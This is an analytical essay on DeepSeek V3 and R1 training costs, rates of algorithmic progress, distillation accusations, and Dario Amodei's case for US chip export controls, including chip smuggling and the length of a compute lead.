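GPT-4 is a better baseline in one respect, because the longer gap makes a single company's choices matter less. Epoch estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, 6.4 times V3's. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 21 months before V3, so the compute needed fell by at least 2.9x a year, almost exactly Epoch's central estimate of algorithmic progress. V3 is clearly the better model, so the true rate is higher. If its improvement over GPT-4 were equivalent to doubling the training compute, the rate would be 4.3x a year. But OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, and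 counting from then would lower both rates.

The fall is steeper in dollars. According to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training its foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. That $100 million is 18 times V3's $5.576 million, which works out to a fall of 5.2x a year. Some of the difference comes from cheaper hardware, since OpenAI used an older generation of chips, and Altman may also have been counting more than one training run. Given those uncertainties, the comparison with GPT-4 gives a range of roughly 3x to 5x a year, with 4x near the middle.

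### Research costs

All these comparisons concern the final training run, which is a small part of the cost of developing a model. Before that run, a company pays for experiments, training data generation, and models it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the two kinds of spending at three companies. The figures for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combine their pre-IPO filings with Epoch's estimates for their models.

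| Company | Spending on research and training compute | Share spent on final runs of released models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

If final training runs made up a share of DeepSeek's compute spending in the same range, a final run of $5.576 million would imply total compute spending of about $25 million to $58 million. This is only an illustration, because DeepSeek hasn't published a breakdown of its spending and the shares cover all the models a company released in the period.

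The omission doesn't bias Amodei's calculation in an obvious way, because his figure for Sonnet is also a training cost.

A subtler problem is that a follower may need less research, because it can skip many failed experiments if a leading company has already found out what works. Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share of their spending on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai doesn't, and MiniMax's share also drops to about 12% without its video models. Three companies are too few to show how much DeepSeek saved this way.

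### Distillation

DeepSeek could also have saved money by distilling a stronger American model. The $5.576 million figure, which Amodei took at face value, would then leave out the cost of training that model.

DeepSeek described using some distillation to train V3, but from its own models. In a passage that Willison quoted, the company said it had transferred reasoning ability to V3 from its then-unreleased R1 series. DeepSeek's researchers later denied that R1's success depended on the output of American rivals, Scientific American reported. They conceded that V3 had probably absorbed some AI-generated text from the web, according to Particle.news' *Nature Publishes DeepSeek R1 Paper, Detailing $294,000 Training and H800 Cluster*. Absorbing such text by accident can have a similar effect to deliberately querying a rival's model, but on a smaller scale.

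The accusations have since become more specific. Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, and that DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot, had run smaller campaigns. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, Reuters reported (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). An unnamed US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

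None of this shows how much V3, trained in 2024, relied on American models. If it relied on them heavily, it would be easier to deny that V3 broke the trend, but V3 would also be poor evidence for the trend, because it would be an example of catch-up progress, which MIRI estimates at 16x to 60x a year. Even at 16x a year, the cost of matching Sonnet would have fallen 11-fold in 10.5 months, twice the 5.4-fold drop in the $30 million example.

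### The cost of R1

R1 changes the totals very little. To estimate its cost, Epoch reconstructed the main round of reinforcement learning, which had about 8,000 steps. It assumed that in each step the model made 64 attempts at each of 1,024 questions, and that an attempt averaged 4,000 tokens. This comes to 2 trillion tokens and about 6 × 10^23 operations, less than a fifth of V3's pretraining. Allowing for uncertainty and for the later rounds, Epoch estimated the cost at $1 million. It took the numbers of questions and attempts from DeepSeek's earlier work and named them as the biggest source of uncertainty.

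DeepSeek later reported in Nature that training R1 cost $294,000, about a third of the estimate. That figure covers 147,000 chip-hours at $2 each. The final run used 512 H800 chips for 80 hours, or about 41,000 chip-hours, so most of the money went on earlier stages. V3 and R1 together cost just under $5.9 million.

No one outside OpenAI can say whether R1 was also on trend, because OpenAI hasn't published what it cost to train o1. The prices of the two models are a poor guide to their training costs. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1 and OpenAI charged $60 for o1, although the models performed about equally well. Epoch attributed most of that 27-fold difference to OpenAI's profit margin.

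ITPro, in *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water*, argued that R1's $294,000 training cost refuted Amodei's 2024 prediction that training a new model could eventually cost more than $100 billion. The article itself mentions that the base model cost another $6 million. More importantly, Amodei was predicting what companies would spend on their most capable models, and that spending can rise while the cost of matching last year's model falls.

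## From falling costs to chip export controls

Amodei argues that companies spend the savings from falling costs on training smarter models. This claim begins his answer to the possible objection that export controls won't work for long because, if the same capability costs a quarter as much every year, a country could eventually train strong models on whatever chips it already has.

### Cheaper training and higher spending

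Amodei argued that companies put their savings into better models, and he expected them to use what they learned from DeepSeek the same way. He described this as the industry's usual practice but gave no spending figures to support it.

Epoch AI made the economic case in early 2025. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella had invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently sometimes increases its total use. Epoch thought the comparison was misleading, because in energy markets the extra use rarely cancels out the saving. Whether total spending on AI rises depends on how strongly demand responds to lower prices. If the price halves and customers use three times as much, spending rises by half. If they use only one and a half times as much, it falls by a quarter.

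Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, even as the price of a calculation collapsed. The share fell after the dot-com crash, possibly because most people who wanted a computer already had one. Epoch expected AI spending to keep rising for longer, because automating human labor would open a far larger market. Labor receives about 60% of US GDP, compared with about 0.6% for computing hardware. But Epoch accepted that spending would fall if progress stalled at roughly the level of existing chatbots. So companies will reinvest only as long as better models earn back their cost.

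Epoch expected V3's main innovations, unlike distillation, to improve even the largest models, which gives the leading companies a reason to train bigger ones.

Spending has since risen, as Amodei expected. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced data-center spending for 2025 nearly 50% above the 2024 record. The price of renting H100 chips from Amazon also rose after DeepSeek's releases. In October 2026 Epoch estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5x a year. That is slower than the roughly sixfold growth of 2023, but it is not the slump investors feared. Cheaper training hasn't reduced the demand for chips, though these figures don't prove that companies put all their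 savings into smarter models, since many of the chips serve users instead.

### Millions of chips and two possible worlds

Amodei's argument that chips are decisive in a contest between countries relies not just on higher spending but on his forecast that AI smarter than almost all humans will need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. Those two numbers are consistent, since he valued 50,000 of Nvidia's chips at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each, and at that price two million would cost $40 billion. But he didn't derive either number from the scaling curve.

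The cost trend can't show that the AI Amodei describes would take millions of chips, because a yearly rate measures how fast a requirement falls, not how large it was at the start. Amodei used the trend for a narrower purpose, to argue that DeepSeek's releases "don't change this", because his calculations had always allowed for falling costs. V3's release gave people who already believed the claim about chips no reason to drop it, and gave doubters no new reason to accept it.

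Amodei was certain that several American companies would have the chips for powerful AI by 2026 or 2027, when he expected it to arrive, but he was unsure whether China would. If it did, the world would be "bipolar", with powerful AI in both the United States and China. Amodei didn't expect that balance to last. He thought China could direct more talent and money to military uses and, with its large industrial base, might take the lead in everything. If China couldn't get the chips, the world would be "unipolar" for at least a while, with only the United States and its allies holding such systems. Because AI can help build better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He called well-enforced export controls the only thing that could keep millions of chips out of China.

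The argument also assumes that neither Chinese chipmakers nor smugglers can make up the shortfall, and that a Chinese system arriving a year late would be too late to matter. The choice between two worlds omits intermediate cases, such as one in which China has a few hundred thousand chips and models somewhat behind the best.

Amodei's dates have moved a little. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he thought this level likely if the scaling laws held for "a year or two longer", which points to 2027 or 2028. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) gives 2028 as the date by which the company expects transformative AI. But the feedback loop behind his unipolar world has become less speculative. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the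 next generation of AI.

### DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek was the obvious test of whether the controls worked, since it had built V3 while they were in force. In the SemiAnalysis report *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which include the H100, H800 and H20. DeepSeek shares them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns it. The analysts estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion, and operating them another $944 million. The table uses a fuller breakdown that also includes some older A100s and that CSIS attributes to SemiAnalysis.

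| Chip | Estimated number | Status under US rules | Likely route to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Legal until October 2022 | High-Flyer bought them in 2021 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Legal until October 2023 | Bought before the ban |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never legal to sell to China | Smuggling, or perhaps rental abroad |
| H20 | 30,000 | Still legal in January 2025 | Ordinary purchase |

A mistake in the first rules allowed Nvidia to sell H800s to China. In October 2022 the US government restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Officials expected Nvidia to need years to design something new for China. Instead, Nvidia lowered the data-exchange speed of its existing designs and left the processing power alone. According to CSIS, officials understood the problem by December 2022 but didn't change the rules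 until October 2023. In the year between the two sets of rules, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though not all of that was for AI chips. Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle H100s while they could legally buy chips nearly as good.

Amodei saw DeepSeek's mix of chips as evidence that the controls were "working and adapting". If they had failed, he argued, DeepSeek would have had only H100s. This inference is reasonable for the H20s, which are much weaker for training and which he also wanted to ban. It is less convincing for V3, which DeepSeek trained on 2,048 H800s, about 4% of its estimated fleet. No realistic control would keep a company from getting 2,048 chips, and Amodei didn't think the controls were ever meant to block even tens of thousands.

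He also claimed that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies, guessing that they had two to three times as many chips. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in July 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". They differ partly because Amodei was counting the chips DeepSeek already had, while Liang was worried about getting more. Amodei's chip count also makes DeepSeek's fleet look more powerful than it was. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, puts the H100's computing performance at 6.7 times the H20's. On that measure, DeepSeek's 30,000 H20s are worth about 4,500 H100s, and its whole Hopper fleet about 24,500. An American company with 100,000 to 150,000 H100s would then have four to six times DeepSeek's computing power for training.

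Amodei thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion. At his own price, a million chips would cost $20 billion. The case of Megaspeed, a company now under scrutiny in Washington, is a test of his view. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. If a large share did, Amodei was too optimistic about how visible such trade would be. CSIS was already more cautious than he was in 2025, when it considered the controls worth having but thought they could at best slow China down.

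### Does scarcity help or hurt?

Brookings credited the controls with making Chinese engineers more efficient, and thought that American companies with plenty of chips feel less pressure to be efficient. Once China can make its own advanced chips, it will have both the chips and the efficient methods.

Lin and Heim replied that if scarcity produced better research, startups with few chips would lead the field. Scarcity may encourage efficiency, but it also limits how many experiments a company can run and how far it can scale up what it finds. CSIS added that American companies were pursuing efficiency too, and that High-Flyer had been obsessed with it before any controls existed. It conceded that the controls influenced which problems DeepSeek worked on, since several of its methods get around the H800's slow data exchange. Brookings was therefore right about the direction of DeepSeek's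 research, but this doesn't show that the controls made DeepSeek better overall, and Liang evidently didn't think they had.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers some evidence on how much compute new methods require. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then recorded the total operations used for the experiments in each original paper and the computing power of the hardware. Researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations under a limit of eight H100s, and about half under a limit on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2. The Transformer would have met both limits, since its inventors trained their models on one machine with eight older chips. Barnett concluded that export controls were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which already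 have enough hardware for this kind of research.

His numbers exclude failed experiments, most of the later work of checking that a method holds up at scale, post-training, and whatever closed companies keep secret. The number of operations used to develop a typical innovation also grew 2.5x a year, and he projects that the median will reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028. DeepSeek's fleet would still easily exceed that.

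So Barnett's result weakens the claim that controls stop China from finding better methods. It doesn't refute Lin and Heim's point about the number of experiments, or Amodei's main argument, which depends on China being unable to use those methods on millions of chips. Anthropic's 2026 paper makes the stronger claim that a compute advantage "compounds into algorithmic advantage". That could become true even if it wasn't in Barnett's data, because when AI systems do much of the research, a company with more chips can run more AI researchers.

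### Open weights and the spread of AI

Thomas Wolf objected to the idea of a race. He thought the idea might make sense if both sides kept their models closed, but anyone could download DeepSeek's models and read how the company had made them. Teams in many countries had already published hundreds of modified versions on Hugging Face.

In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei answered that open weights were irrelevant to his main fear, an authoritarian government with more powerful models than America's. He wrote that the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military. He denied ever wanting to ban open models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His point about secret models answers Wolf's objection for future models, because a company that publishes one model can withhold the next. But Wolf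 was right about V3 and R1 themselves, which gave China no exclusive advantage.

An unnamed Chinese engineer accepted more of Amodei's case in a widely shared rebuttal, which Geopolitechs printed in English in *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*. He agreed that V3 was a predictable result that any well-funded and capable team could have reached, and that the controls might delay some Chinese breakthroughs. But he compared AI to energy and cloud computing, technologies that eventually spread everywhere, and thought capital markets and alternative hardware would provide ways around the restrictions in the long run.

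Amodei can grant nearly all of this, since his unipolar world may be temporary. The two disagree about whether a country can turn a lead of a year or two into a lasting advantage.

### How long a chip advantage lasts

The cost trend that Amodei used to play down V3 also limits what the controls can achieve. Suppose the leader trains its best model with k times as much compute as the follower has, and the compute needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of r each year. The follower can then match the leader's model after ln k / ln r years. The table applies this formula to Epoch's central estimate of algorithmic progress and to MIRI's much higher range for catch-up progress.

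| Leader's compute advantage | At 3x a year | At 16x a year | At 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 18 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 10x | 25 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 25x | 35 months | 14 months | 9 months |

These delays are probably overestimates, because the follower's supply of chips usually grows in the meantime. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in total computing power at about 10x.

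Keeping a lead of exactly one year takes a compute advantage equal to the yearly catch-up rate, and keeping a two-year lead takes the square of that rate. In its 2026 paper, Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months and cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. That is enough for a two-year lead if the catch-up rate is 3x a year, but too little for even a one-year lead if the rate is 16x. Anthropic's hope is therefore realistic only if catch-up is slower than MIRI estimates, or if American companies can slow it by stopping distillation. This helps explain why Anthropic asks for action on distillation as well as chips.

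A short lead could still matter a great deal if AI speeds up its own development, because more progress would then happen in ten months than before. But the follower would also progress faster, especially if it could learn from the leader's published models.

### Chips and models by late 2026

Since January 2025 the United States has both loosened and tightened its controls. In April 2025 it began requiring licenses for the H20, which Amodei had wanted to ban, and that summer it agreed to grant them. The dispute then moved to the more powerful H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the official in charge of export controls had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales to China faster.

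For years, Chinese companies could also rent time in foreign data centers on Nvidia chips they weren't allowed to buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule meant to stop companies based in China and other embargoed countries from training advanced models this way. The rule requires data centers and chip exporters to check who owns or controls their customers. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of resale. The rule took effect three days later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), so it can't yet have had much influence on Chinese models.

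Amodei's forecast about China's own chips has held up better. Anthropic's 2026 paper cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, is projected to produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion, but even tripling the 2026 figure would put Huawei at only 12% of Nvidia's output.

The gap between US and Chinese models hasn't tracked the gap in chips. In January 2025 Amodei judged DeepSeek's V3 to be level with American models 7 to 10 months older. In 2026 Anthropic estimated that US models were at least several months ahead, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* put the lead at "several months or more". That July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above most models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against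 Open Models* (2026). Moonshot also published the model's weights, two months after Anthropic had written that Chinese companies seemed to be moving away from open releases.

These are rough estimates made in different ways, but they don't suggest that the American lead has grown. This casts some doubt on the claim that the supply of chips decides who leads, since America has far more chips but only a small lead. Amodei attributed the small gap to "rampant" smuggling and to distillation, which he said could bring China to within a few months of the frontier. The high catch-up rates that MIRI measured would also keep the gap small. The well-enforced controls that Amodei's argument assumes have never existed for long enough to test, so the small gap doesn't refute him, but his case for what strict controls would achieve is still a forecast.

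By September 2026, Amodei also wanted the lead to allow time for safety work. He called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that this work could keep up, and argued that they could coordinate this without the United States losing its lead. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him as saying that his measures against China could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". In the same article, the Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang called this contradictory, since Amodei also says that pacing AI worldwide will require China's cooperation. The two aims are compatible if a larger lead gives America room to slow down and something to bargain with, which is roughly Anthropic's position. But China would have to cooperate with the country restricting its access to chips, and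 if it were catching up fast, there would be little time to negotiate.
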